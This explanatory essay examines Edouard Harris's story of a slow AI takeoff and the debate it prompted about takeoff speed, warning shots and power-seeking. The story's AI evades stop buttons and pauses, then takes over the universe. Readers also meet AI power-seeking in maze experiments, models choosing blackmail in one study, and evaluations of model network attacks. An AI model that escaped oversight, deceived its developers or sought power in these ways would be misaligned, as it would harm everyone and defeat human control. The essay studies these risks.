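# Edouard Harris's "AI takeoff story": gradual AI progress that ends in catastrophe

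## What happens in the story, and why was it written?

*AI takeoff story* is a short science fiction story that Edouard Harris published on 27 September 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. For most of the story, ByteDance, Google, Apple and other companies put better and better AI into their products because it makes them money. Then, in one sentence, the world ends while a careful laboratory is training its largest model. The subtitle, "a continuation of progress by other means", plays on Clausewitz's remark that war continues politics by other means. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, a small company that wrote a report on AI risk for the US State Department, as TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported in March 2024.

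### Takeoff, slow and continuous

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* defines the end of takeoff as the point when a system is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI going from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one.

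People have argued for years about how long this would take. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 post, and most discussion of "slow takeoff" since then follows his usage.

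A slow takeoff, in this sense, lasts years and has large economic effects before the most powerful systems exist. Under Christiano's test, world output must complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current pace at about one doubling every 25 years, which works out to a little under 3% annual growth. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

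If output grows by 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years, it more than doubles (1.1 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3 ≈ 2.1). If a year of 100% growth follows, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 100% in the fourth, it also doubles over the four years. But nearly all of that growth comes in the last year, and no four-year doubling finished before it, so the takeoff is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, reasoning that people can usually build a weaker version of a technology before the full one, and that a weaker version of very powerful AI would already be very valuable. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

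"Slow" is relative here. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "moderate" for those that last months or years.

Continuous takeoff is a different idea, though people often confuse the two. In a continuous takeoff, capability follows existing trends without sudden jumps, but progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200 changes everything in society, even though the rate of progress is the same. The LessWrong writer Raemon complained about the confusion in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would start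 speeding up AI development earlier.

Harris's story contains years of gradual, visible economic change, which is what people usually picture when they talk about slow takeoff. But Harris confirmed to a reader that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI, takes place just before the ending.

### Where the story came from

Seven weeks earlier, on 6 August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo had posted *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote it for a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete accounts of how the future might go. The method was to write a history of 2022, take it as given, write a history of 2023, and continue year by year. Kokotajlo complained that in most stories, authors choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it. Most serious discussion of AI, meanwhile, dealt in abstractions such as growth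 rates and timelines. Writing out one concrete path can show its author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed.

Kokotajlo hoped that others would write more of these and offered to help them. When Harris's story appeared, Kokotajlo welcomed it in the comments as the kind of writing he had hoped his earlier piece would inspire, and added fourteen questions and criticisms. (Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a much better-known scenario, as Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* recounts.) Harris thanks Kokotajlo and Rohin Shah for feedback, but says another researcher, Vladimir Mikulik, suggested writing the story, so it would be too much to call it a direct reply to Kokotajlo.

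Kokotajlo's piece gives years, parameter counts and training costs, and the published part stops in 2026 with civilisation still standing. Harris's story continues to the end of the universe and gives no dates, only hints such as a mention of "iOS 19". Harris explained in the comments that the aim was to explore how a plausible technical model of AI progress would interact with the culture and finances of particular companies, and that a chain of events was enough for this. Harris also had no strong view on timing, and suspected that the main obstacle to larger models in 2021 was office politics. Somebody inside a large company had to win approval for an enormous investment, and nobody outside could predict when that would happen.

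### The rules of the story's universe

Harris begins with a prologue on how AI works in the story's universe, which is "a lot like ours". In that universe, the scaling hypothesis is completely right, so larger models, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) are enough to make AI much more capable.

The researchers in the story arrive at a rule of thumb that every neural network architecture, or design, has a maximum capability. How close training gets to that maximum depends on the size and diversity of the data and the amount of compute. For example, a network might become smart by training on a quadrillion words of text, but not on a quadrillion games of tic-tac-toe, however long it trains. Cleaning the data hardly matters, because with enough scale the network learns to tell signal from noise.

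The maximum rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Surprisingly, it is also higher for simple architectures than for sophisticated ones, and beyond a certain point the researchers' cleverness only slows them down. Harris calls this "a bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing compute outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Harris's reason, given in the comments, is that people do not understand the problem well enough to put the right assumptions into a design, so the fewer they put in, the better.

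If all this is true, the advantage goes to whoever has a lot of data, can pay for a lot of compute, and believes the rule early. Large technology companies fit this description fairly well, and they are most of the story's characters.

Harris also proposed that companies deploy AI first where they get the fastest feedback on the quality of its output. With short videos, that feedback comes within seconds, when the viewer keeps watching or swipes away. TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin already have a recommendation algorithm that predicts how viewers will respond, and Harris pointed out that developers could use those predictions as a reward signal for training a video generator. A system that produces thousands of videos a day and learns from every viewing can improve very quickly, whereas the developers of an AI that designed bridges would wait years to learn how good its designs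 were.

Harris stated the principle in a single phrase and worked it out in detail only for short video. It fits the rest of the plot fairly well. Business software comes after entertainment, and it gets its feedback more slowly, from customers who keep paying or ask for changes. Trading fits less well, since a trader learns the result of a trade almost at once but the hedge funds appear late in the story. However, Harris introduces them with "meanwhile", so the trading systems may have been at work for some time before anybody noticed.

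### From news articles to the stock market

A global chip shortage causes delays at first. It clears within a year or so, and the plot starts as supply chains return to normal.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tries out a language model that writes some of the articles on its news app, Toutiao. Few people in the West notice, partly because of the language barrier and partly because the articles are not very good. After some months the articles improve, and within a year they make up most of what the app offers. Harris thought this was a natural step for ByteDance, because it had the capital and had always relied more on algorithms than on users sharing things with each other. Harris imagined that staff would screen and edit the early articles by hand.

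Next, videos by a handful of AI-generated creators, called "synthetics", appear on Douyin. The synthetics are wildly popular, and ByteDance extends them to TikTok. There it adds what Harris calls super-personalization, in which a model uses each user's viewing history to make different videos for each user. The recommendation algorithm favours whatever keeps people watching, so human creators sink down the rankings. Experts worry that the videos contain covert political propaganda, but they struggle to check because no two people see the same feed.

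Every other social network is now losing users to something more entertaining. Twitter's engagement falls alarmingly, and soon synthetic tweets fill most of the timeline. Facebook puts synthetic influencers on Instagram, which it owns, and also collects the sponsorship money that advertisers used to pay human influencers. The original Facebook app is harder to change because it exists to show people what their friends are doing. Managers argue about whether they can replace friends' posts with synthetic ones, but the app loses daily users every week, and Mark Zuckerberg gives in after a brutal call with investors. Snapchat offers "Magic Filters", which turn a few seconds of random video into exactly the story the user wanted to tell. Eventually, Snapchat users only have to press a button, as users of the other apps do.

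Retailers pay for all of this. They used to reach customers partly through their own free posts. Nobody looks at those posts any more, so retailers have to buy advertisements, and their margins shrink. A few observers notice more complaints of insomnia.

The plot then moves from entertainment to work. At its annual developer conference, Google announces a model that can write simple SaaS products from a description in plain language. SaaS ("software as a service") is software that customers rent over the web; Harris roughly defined it for a puzzled reader as any business task that touches a spreadsheet. The public is astonished, but hears nothing more for months and decides that the announcement was a publicity stunt. Google is meanwhile doing the slow work of turning the demonstration into a product for its enormous user base. A year later, anyone who searches for business software sees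 a box at the top of the page where they can type in the features they need. Google then generates the software at a fraction of the usual price and alters it on request. Businesses already use Google to look for software, so Google can now sell it to them itself.

Harris shows the damage through Y Combinator, the Californian start-up programme, which admits more than 200 SaaS companies in June. Fewer than 100 remain when they present to investors at the end of August, and only a few dozen of those raise money, all at valuations below $15 million.

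The US Department of Justice sues Google under antitrust law, and the case reaches the Supreme Court, which rules for Google. The court sees no harm to consumers because rival products still appear in the search results, Google charges far less, and users can switch search engines at any time. Congress considers changing the law, but many of its members own large stakes in the cloud companies, and reform is slow. The European Commission rules against Google, largely because Google's box is the only option fully visible on a phone before the user scrolls. In a settlement, Google pays a large fine and agrees to let European software companies bid for equally prominent advertising space. "Predictably, this has no effect", Harris writes. Rivals have to pay Google for the space and still compete against its cheaper product.

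The established software companies hold out longer. Salesforce, for example, has big customers who would find it very hard to leave. But developers' salaries are the largest cost at such firms, so almost all of them rush to automate programming. Apple, which has long quarrelled with the developers who sell through its App Store, builds a model into its phones that generates personalised apps without them. OpenAI also opens a service that generates software. GitHub, the site where programmers share their code, puts its open-source projects behind a login and blocks automated copying. Developers around the world protest, but they have less leverage than they used to.

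By now almost nobody can build an audience from scratch. Software companies that still find customers through search advertisements must bid nearly all the profit they expect from each customer. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, doubles in a year, driven by the technology giants. Harris gives no figure for world output, so readers cannot apply Christiano's test to the story.

Meanwhile, Medallion starts losing money in one small commodity market. Medallion is a real hedge fund, and in the story it is the most successful in the world. Its risk system flags the pattern of losses in less than an hour. The losses look like front-running, an illegal practice in which a trader learns of someone's order and trades ahead of it. Medallion has dealt with fraud many times, and its staff make discreet inquiries and notify the regulators. They find nothing and have to conclude that a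 new competitor is beating them fairly.

A second anomaly appears a few days later in a somewhat busier market, and a dozen more follow over the next three weeks. The unknown trader is learning and moving towards the largest markets. Medallion has lost only a few hundredths of a percent so far, but its researchers cannot work out why a particular trade went wrong or what to fix, because the fund has always traded on patterns it cannot explain. It does so on the theory that rivals would copy any trade that somebody could explain.

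At the end of the year share prices have risen enormously again, yet the hedge funds that publish their results report almost nothing but losses. Harris left readers to guess why, then explained in the comments that other hedge funds, which do not publish results, are trading with sophisticated AI. Harris thought technology companies would not bother to trade this way, because their existing businesses earn a better return and the trouble with regulators and business partners would not be worth it.

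### Codex 4 and the end of the world

At this point OpenAI's products are selling well, but the company cannot match its richer competitors' spending on compute. It sells itself to Microsoft on the understanding that it will stay independent and honour its charter. With Microsoft's money, it starts work on Codex 4, a model that will cost over $10 billion in compute alone.

OpenAI develops Codex 4 as a safety project, to help solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want. It is in a hurry because secretive hedge funds are rumoured to be spending heavily on ever larger models. The commercial race therefore motivates the safety project, as it did everything before it.

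The team wants insights that no human has had yet, so a model that only learns to predict the next word of human writing is not enough. They combine next-word prediction with self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself, and with direct feedback from people.

The team quarantines the system during training and puts a hard limit on its compute. Safety specialists read samples of the code it generates in real time, and each has a button that stops the training. Harris calls the button an "andon cord", after the cord that a Toyota factory worker can pull to halt the production line. The specialists are to press it at the slightest anomaly, and they won't have to justify doing so. The team also pauses training after every tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training data) to inspect the model with the latest transparency techniques and make safety adjustments.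 Training resumes only if every senior engineer on the alignment team agrees. These precautions make the work very slow and about ten times as expensive.

"Not long after this, the world ends."

Harris does not say how, or even that Codex 4 is responsible. The next paragraph is about a woman called Jessica, who dies too quickly to notice. Harris writes that even if she had seen it coming, she would have understood it no better than a tomato would understand a financial analysis of the Kraft Heinz Company, and he adds that tomatoes and companies no longer exist either.

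From here on, Harris writes from something close to the AI's own point of view, in the flat language of an engineering report. The system had waited a few extra milliseconds to give itself the best chance of success. At its speed that was a very long time, and it gave up real processing power by waiting. The wait proved unnecessary, though it was the right decision on the information available. Harris said that Jessica is an average person and that the AI does not care about her, though some readers may think she is someone important whose death was worth waiting for. Harris included the delay to show that the precautions held the AI back by only a few milliseconds.

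Only physical law now limits the system. It meets no rivals, and there was never a realistic chance that it would, because humanity was the product of several freak coincidences in a row. It goes on to process all the free energy in San Francisco's forward light cone, which is everywhere a signal leaving the city could ever reach. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and this detail is the closest Harris comes to naming a culprit. Once the system has gathered all the energy it can, it starts using that energy to push the universe towards a final, fully optimised state. Harris never says what that state is, only that the universe gets closer to it for ever and nothing else happens.

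## What did readers object to, and what did Harris concede?

Harris answered all fourteen of Kokotajlo's points and then revised the story, so the version now online differs from the one Kokotajlo read.

### The revisions

In the original text, unemployment claims reach their highest level since the start of the Covid crisis in the same year that the S&P 500 doubles. Kokotajlo asked where so many lost jobs could have come from. By that point in the story, AI has replaced basic programming and much of the work of writing and making videos. From a quick search, Kokotajlo estimated, with little confidence, that between half a million and a million Americans did such work, out of more than 100 million with jobs. Even if all of these programmers, writers and video-makers became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Harris had imagined other things happening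 in the economy but had neither written them down nor thought them through. He still expected unemployment to rise, though not necessarily that far or that fast, and he deleted the sentence about unemployment claims.

In the original version of the story, Codex 4 cost nearly $1 billion in compute. The story gives no dates, so the price was one of the few clues to the year. Kokotajlo pointed out that, under the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's projections, it implied that the world would end before 2025. Harris called the figure a major error and raised it to over $10 billion.

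Harris also cut passages about autonomous drones and American cyberwarfare software that improves itself. Kokotajlo could not see what they were for, since the AI at the end would apparently have won without them. Harris had kept them partly because he felt he ought to say something about military uses, and partly because they prepared the reader for a later scene in which OpenAI debates whether to let Codex 4 improve itself. He cut that scene too, for a different reason.

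In one scene, OpenAI lets Codex 4 suggest changes to its own code during training, hoping to find a better architecture. Kokotajlo thought this clashed with the prologue, where simple architectures beat sophisticated ones. He also doubted the prologue's rule itself, and thought complicated designs do help, but much less than extra compute. Harris replied that the rule applies to human designers, and that a complicated design by an AI could still beat a simple one.

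This led him to meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A network trained on many different tasks can often learn a new one from a few examples, with no change to its parameters, because training has built something like a learning procedure inside it. Harris argued that such a network already redesigns its own architecture "in some sense". On this view, self-improvement is just meta-learning taken to its limit, and an explicit mechanism for it adds nothing.

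Without the scene, nobody in the story chooses to allow self-improvement, so a reader can no longer conclude that OpenAI should simply have refused. But the argument is loose, because under the prologue's rule every architecture has a maximum capability, and Codex 4 trains under a hard limit on compute. A network that reorganises its own calculations still has the same parameters and hardware. Either that maximum is already high enough for the system to end the world, or something else has to happen before the system can exceed it, and Harris did not say which.

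Kokotajlo's doubts about the story's opening did not change the plot. Kokotajlo found it somewhat implausible that AI-generated articles and videos would crowd out human creators so early. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, could not have done it even with extra training. Kokotajlo suspected that it would take AI close to human level, or what the researcher Joe Carlsmith calls APS-AI, meaning AI that makes plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms people at skills that bring power, such as persuasion. If so, the story's order of events does not work, because the AI that takes over TikTok would be nearly as capable as the AI that ends the world, leaving little time for the years of commerce in between.

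Harris thought ByteDance could build a large enough language model within about two years. Apart from size, the main obstacle he saw was how much text a model could process at once, and researchers were making progress on that. He conceded more on video, where the technology lagged and he was less sure what would work.

Another reader saw a similar gap in software. Harris had described Google's software generator as more or less a better version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model. The reader pointed out that Codex could write only one function at a time, and compared the gap between that and a finished product to the gap between ten lines of code and all of Gmail.

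### Why does nobody overtake the careful project?

Kokotajlo asked why Microsoft would pay for such slow and expensive precautions when it did not seem especially worried about AI risk in 2021. He also asked why a less careful rival would not finish first.

Harris admitted that the story contains no official reason in Microsoft's case. He had taken some liberties because he did not expect such precautions to matter much. But he thought companies would soon find that poor alignment was holding back their products, since a big model that doesn't do what its owner wants is hard to sell. He thought they might then draw a wider lesson about safety.

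His answer about competitors changes the story more. Harris deliberately left open the possibility that a less cautious company had beaten OpenAI, and he considered this the more plausible way for things to go wrong, "even though the text strongly implies otherwise". But he also thought it marginally plausible that nobody else had yet committed the money, since few organisations can afford a project on this scale.

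A less cautious rival fits the rumours about hedge funds but fits the last scene less well. This is because the AI spreads out from San Francisco, and the delay of a few milliseconds makes most sense if the AI had precautions to overcome.

The two readings suggest different remedies. If Codex 4 destroyed the world, stop buttons, pauses and unanimous votes failed, and the field needs better techniques. If a hedge fund did it, those techniques never had a chance to work, and the remedy is to make everyone use them or to stop the race. The published text points readers towards the first reading, in which a careful project fails, although Harris believed in that version less.

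### The missing step

Kokotajlo's twelfth point was a question about the sentence in which the world ends: "What exactly went wrong?" Kokotajlo fully expected OpenAI's precautions to fail but wanted to know how Harris thought they would fail.

A commenter called Aegeus made the same complaint about AI-risk stories in general. They tend to start with believable developments in the near future, end with a superintelligence that uses nanotechnology to turn the universe into paperclips (the standard example of a pointless goal), and leave out the steps in between. Aegeus enjoyed the believable part, but thought those missing steps are what everyone wants to know about AI risk. Harris does hint that, with so many companies building AI, one of them might stumble on a system that improves itself and then works out nanotechnology. Aegeus replied that implying an answer exists is different from giving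 it.

Harris agreed with the criticism. He told Kokotajlo that he had a specific model of how AI could cause a catastrophe, but that publishing it might be slightly risky. He had shown it to a couple of people and offered to discuss it in private. He had not wanted the story to contradict this model, and ended up implying an ending he did not think very likely, which he summarised as "OpenAI carefully tries to train an aligned AI but it blows up". He called the OpenAI part of the story kludgy. He thought the story was worth posting for its early part, which describes how simple networks become capable through scale and how companies deploy them first where feedback is fastest.

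He also held that any account of a takeover by a far more capable mind must eventually stop making sense to human readers. Aegeus was asking only for one intermediate step before the AI can rearrange matter as it likes, and this was the third story Aegeus had seen skip that step. Aegeus also suspected that such stories misidentify the source of the danger. If someone invents a ball of tiny machines that can take over the world before anyone reacts, everybody dies whether an AI or a human controls them, so the danger comes from the machines, and it is not clear that anyone can build them.

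The published text never mentions nanotechnology. Aegeus inferred it from the way Jessica, tomatoes and companies vanish all at once, and Harris went along with the inference in his reply. Even if Aegeus is right about the machines, AI could still matter a great deal, because it might invent them decades before people would, and because a human owner would usually have a reason not to kill everyone. The more damaging part of the objection is that nobody knows how hard such machines are to make. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes this complaint about the whole field, arguing that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely work out how difficult it would be to build nanotechnology or the other inventions they expect from it.

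Harris split the missing step in two. In one part, an AI with free access to the internet invents nanotechnology, and he did not expect anyone to have a good model of how that would happen. The best analogy he knew was "That Alien Message", a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humanity takes the AI's role and has to outwit slower, duller beings who run its universe as a simulation. The story shows how much a fast civilisation could do with its extra time to think. It is a weaker guide to experiments, which faster thinking cannot speed up and cannot always replace. In the other part, a confined AI escapes onto the internet. Harris expected the world to skip this because nobody would confine the AI in the first place, which is another departure from his own plot, where OpenAI quarantines Codex 4.

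In answer to Kokotajlo's last question, Harris confirmed that the story includes an intelligence explosion. It happens between the Codex 4 scene and Jessica's death, so the AI that kills her is far more capable than anything in the story's economy. The explosion explains how the AI became so capable, but not what it did with that ability.

Readers can judge whether ByteDance would behave as Harris describes, or whether Google could turn a demonstration into a product in a year, but nobody outside Harris's small circle can judge how likely the catastrophe is, whether better precautions would have prevented it, or whether there would have been any warning. Harris may have had a good reason for silence, but outsiders cannot tell whether the undisclosed idea is dangerous or weak. Readers have also had to invent their own explanations. One suggested that the mysterious trader that beats Medallion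 was a general AI that had already escaped and was raising money to buy compute, but was not sure the idea made sense.

Other writers have been more open about the mechanism. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story set against the machine learning of 2022, builds its takeover from effects that researchers had already published. Harris later came to favour describing the danger more frankly. In 2025 he wrote that people who talk to the US government about AI no longer have to choose between being honest and being effective, whereas in 2023 he had met heavy resistance to printing the word "extinction" in his company's report. His comments leave open whether he would now publish the mechanism.

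### Gathering power, then spending it

About a year after the story, Harris gave a fuller account of what an AI might do once nothing can stop it. It came out of research on power-seeking at his company, Gladstone AI. The research used a measure called POWER, which the AI researcher Alex Turner and colleagues had defined. It captures how useful a position is to an agent that does not yet know its goal:

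POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, R(s) is the reward it gets there, and V(s) is the most reward it can collect from there on, including R(s). The average is over all the goals the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the agent is in a maze where each cell carries a random reward between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 0, so only the next move matters. The best of n cells within reach is worth n/(n + 1) on average. At a dead end, the agent can stay or leave, which gives 2/3. At a junction with three exits, it can choose among four cells, including its own, which gives 4/5. As γ rises, the advantage shifts from local junctions to the centre of the maze.

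A commenter asked why anyone would average over goals, since an AI built only to make paperclips could be very powerful yet useless for any other purpose. Harris answered that such an AI would go through two phases. It would first gather POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into a giant computer, which would be just as useful for making thumbtacks, safety pins or pencils. It would then use up that POWER making paperclips. Each step towards a universe of paperclips would leave it less able to do anything else, until its POWER reached zero.

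The AI in the last lines of the 2021 story follows the same course, gathering energy until it reaches "peak instrumental power" and then spending it. This may also explain why Harris could leave the universe's final state blank, since on this account an AI would gather energy in much the same way whatever it wanted.

Harris called the account hypothetical and said it could be tested on a small scale by following agents through a maze to see whether their POWER first rises and then falls. The experiments he and a colleague published measured something else. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents in a 31-cell maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent learned first, and its behaviour then stayed fixed while the AI agent learned, because a powerful AI would presumably learn much faster than people.

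Although the agents had unrelated goals, positions that were better for one tended to be worse for the other. When both agents were far-sighted (γ = 0.99), the correlation between their POWER was about −0.32. It fell to −0.45 once the researchers forbade the agents to share a cell, because the AI agent could then trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest where it could do so. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the researchers raised γ above 0.9, which surprised them.

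These figures describe what a position is worth to an agent, not what the agent does there. Harris noted that the AI agent valued being able to block the corridor but preferred to keep its own options open rather than stand in the entrance. The rewards were random and evenly spread, unlike most rewards in the real world. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledged that they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

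Philosophers dispute how far such results generalise. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the argument that AI will probably seek power because power helps with so many goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in that argument, but concludes that it has little predictive value without some knowledge of the agent's goals. The argument is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The AI at the end of Harris's story fits that description, but hardly any system before it does.

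There is also some evidence from real language models. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models could either fail at a task or succeed by doing something harmful, such as blackmail, and consistently chose harm. The study is relevant to whether an AI would hurt people to reach a goal, but it doesn't show how an AI would get from blackmail to control of the world.

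We can't learn that from the maze experiments either, because they start with an AI that already has an overwhelming advantage over the human. When a commenter pointed out that AI might not have this advantage in the short term, Harris agreed that the set-up was a useful model of the limit case but not of the transition to it.

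## Does the story show that slow takeoff is unsafe?

Harris never wrote that his story shows slow takeoff is unsafe. But the world in it ends after years of visible AI progress, so readers can easily take the story as a reply to people who find a slow takeoff reassuring.

### Why a slow takeoff might be safer

Rohin Shah, who later gave Harris feedback on the story, explained the reassuring view to AI Impacts in August 2019, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those most worried about the long-term future did nothing more about it. His main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. People could then correct AI systems while they were in use, and some AI would probably fail in a survivable way before any failed in a way that killed everyone.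 Shah expected researchers to learn from such failures instead of just patching the symptoms. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once somebody noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair.

The interviewers asked about failures that people misread. For example, an AI might hide information on purpose, and its developers might mistake this for an ordinary error and build a bigger version. Shah thought an AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught a weaker system doing so first. He admitted he had no particular argument for this.

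*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) presents the case as OpenAI's leaders seemed to see it. Its two authors did not fully believe this case but wanted to state it as strongly as they could. It argues that such a takeoff gives governments time to write rules, and that no model is so much more capable than the last that the previous safety methods stop working. Developers can also use each generation to help align the next. A month during takeoff is more useful for safety research than a month before it, because researchers then have powerful systems to experiment on.

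The post concludes from this that it may be safer to build AI soon. If developers wait, unused computing power may build up (a "compute overhang"), and somebody could later use it all at once to make a sudden jump. A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology.

### The argument a reader could take from the story

Harris did not set out a counter-argument, but a reader could reconstruct one like this:

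1. Each improvement in AI earns money for the company that makes it, so companies keep going.
2. The changes that everyone can see, in entertainment, software and share prices, do not reveal how close AI is to being able to destroy humanity.
3. Once an AI is capable enough, precautions like those around Codex 4 fail to hold it.

So a takeoff with years of visible economic change can still end in catastrophe, without any useful warning.

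Most of the story illustrates the commercial premise, as when Facebook's managers give in and fill the friends' feed with synthetics.

The story only partly illustrates the claim about visible change. People notice insomnia, failing start-ups and strange trades, but can't tell from these signs what is coming. Shah, however, was talking about failures of the AI itself, and no AI in the story gets caught lying to its owners or breaking out of a test. Harris doesn't explain whether such failures happened unnoticed or, if they didn't happen, why not.

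Harris assumes that the precautions fail. He describes the failure in one sentence, and the explanation is part of the step he chose not to publish.

Even if all three premises are true, the story supports only a limited conclusion about slow takeoff. It isn't a counterexample to the 2023 post, which defends a takeoff that is both slow and continuous, because an intelligence explosion comes just before the ending. The story also doesn't compare slow takeoff with fast takeoff, which might have been worse. Shah's 90% is consistent with an ending like Harris's. A story can show that an outcome is conceivable, but not that it is likely, and each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written. Paul Christiano conceded this about his own scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019), writing that any precise vision of catastrophe must be highly unlikely.

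### S-curves and large steps

The argument most needs a reason why gradual progress would give no warning. Two months after the story, Harris offered one in the comments on a November 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

The commenters were arguing about GPT-3, which did about as well as the existing trend predicted on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. But it could also do things that earlier models could not, such as simple arithmetic, and apparently nobody had predicted this from the trend. Harris thought these new abilities mattered more for safety than the test score. Breaking out of confinement is also an ability, and a trend in text prediction doesn't show when a model will gain it.

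Another commenter found it a little suspicious that the quantity that supposedly jumps is hard to measure, while the quantity that moves smoothly is easy to measure. Harris saw some truth in this and said it might point to a fundamental gap in his understanding. But he replied that arithmetic is easy to measure, and GPT-3's performance at it had jumped too.

His explanation was that performance on a task follows an S-curve, which stays near zero, climbs and then levels off. Developers build models in discrete steps, each much larger than the last, so one step can take them from the bottom of the curve to halfway up. Harris feared that the same could happen with the ability to end the world, "with no detectable warning shot beforehand".

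An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model's success rate at some dangerous task is

success = 1/(1 + e^(−5x))

where x is the model's compute in powers of ten, counted from the midpoint of the curve. At x = 0 the model succeeds half the time, and at x = −1 it has a tenth of that compute. The first model starts at x = −1.

| Compute, as a multiple of the first model's | Success rate |
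|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 38% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 16 | 74% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

A developer that multiplies its compute by ten at each step sees 0.7%, then 50%, then 99.3%, while one that doubles it at each step sees 0.7%, 3%, 12%, 38% and 74%. Both are on the same smooth curve, but only the developer that doubles its compute gets much warning.

That developer could even forecast what comes next. In this example the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals 5x, so it rises by about 1.5 with every doubling. A developer who has measured 3% and 12% can extend the line to predict 38% and 74% for the next two doublings. A single measurement of 0.7% doesn't allow this, because one point doesn't determine a line.

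The warning also depends on how thoroughly people test. If a model succeeds at a task 0.7% of the time and its developers try it ten times, they have a 93% chance of seeing no successes. With a hundred tries, they have about an even chance of seeing at least one.

This raises a difficulty for Harris's ending. The Codex 4 team pauses after each tenth of an epoch. If training lasts one epoch, and capability depends on the compute used so far, the team can inspect the model at 10%, 20%, 30% of the final compute, and so on. Suppose the finished model is at the midpoint of the invented curve. Its success rate is 0.7% at the first pause, 3% at the second, 12% at the fourth and 50% at the end. The pauses turn one large step into several small ones, so the team should get plenty of warning, unless it tests for the wrong ability or the system hides what it can do.

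Testing for the right ability may be the harder part, because nobody can run a safe and realistic test of whether a model can end the world. Harris's reply about arithmetic, which is easy to test, shows that measurable abilities can jump, but it doesn't resolve the other commenter's suspicion about the ability Harris feared most. In practice, testers have to measure narrower abilities that might contribute to a catastrophe, such as hacking.

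### Jumps and warnings in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

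AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

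The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

Tests like this can also make progress look more sudden than it is, because they count only complete attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets through each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack 19% of the time. If it improves to 99% per step, that rises to 72%. In April, Opus 4.6 had not completed a single attack, but the average number of steps it got through showed how close it was getting.

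The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on easier tasks and found much smaller differences. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection. This is roughly what Harris's mechanism predicts. Each test has its own S-curve, and a new model seems to leap on a test when the curve is steep between the old model's ability and the new one's. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

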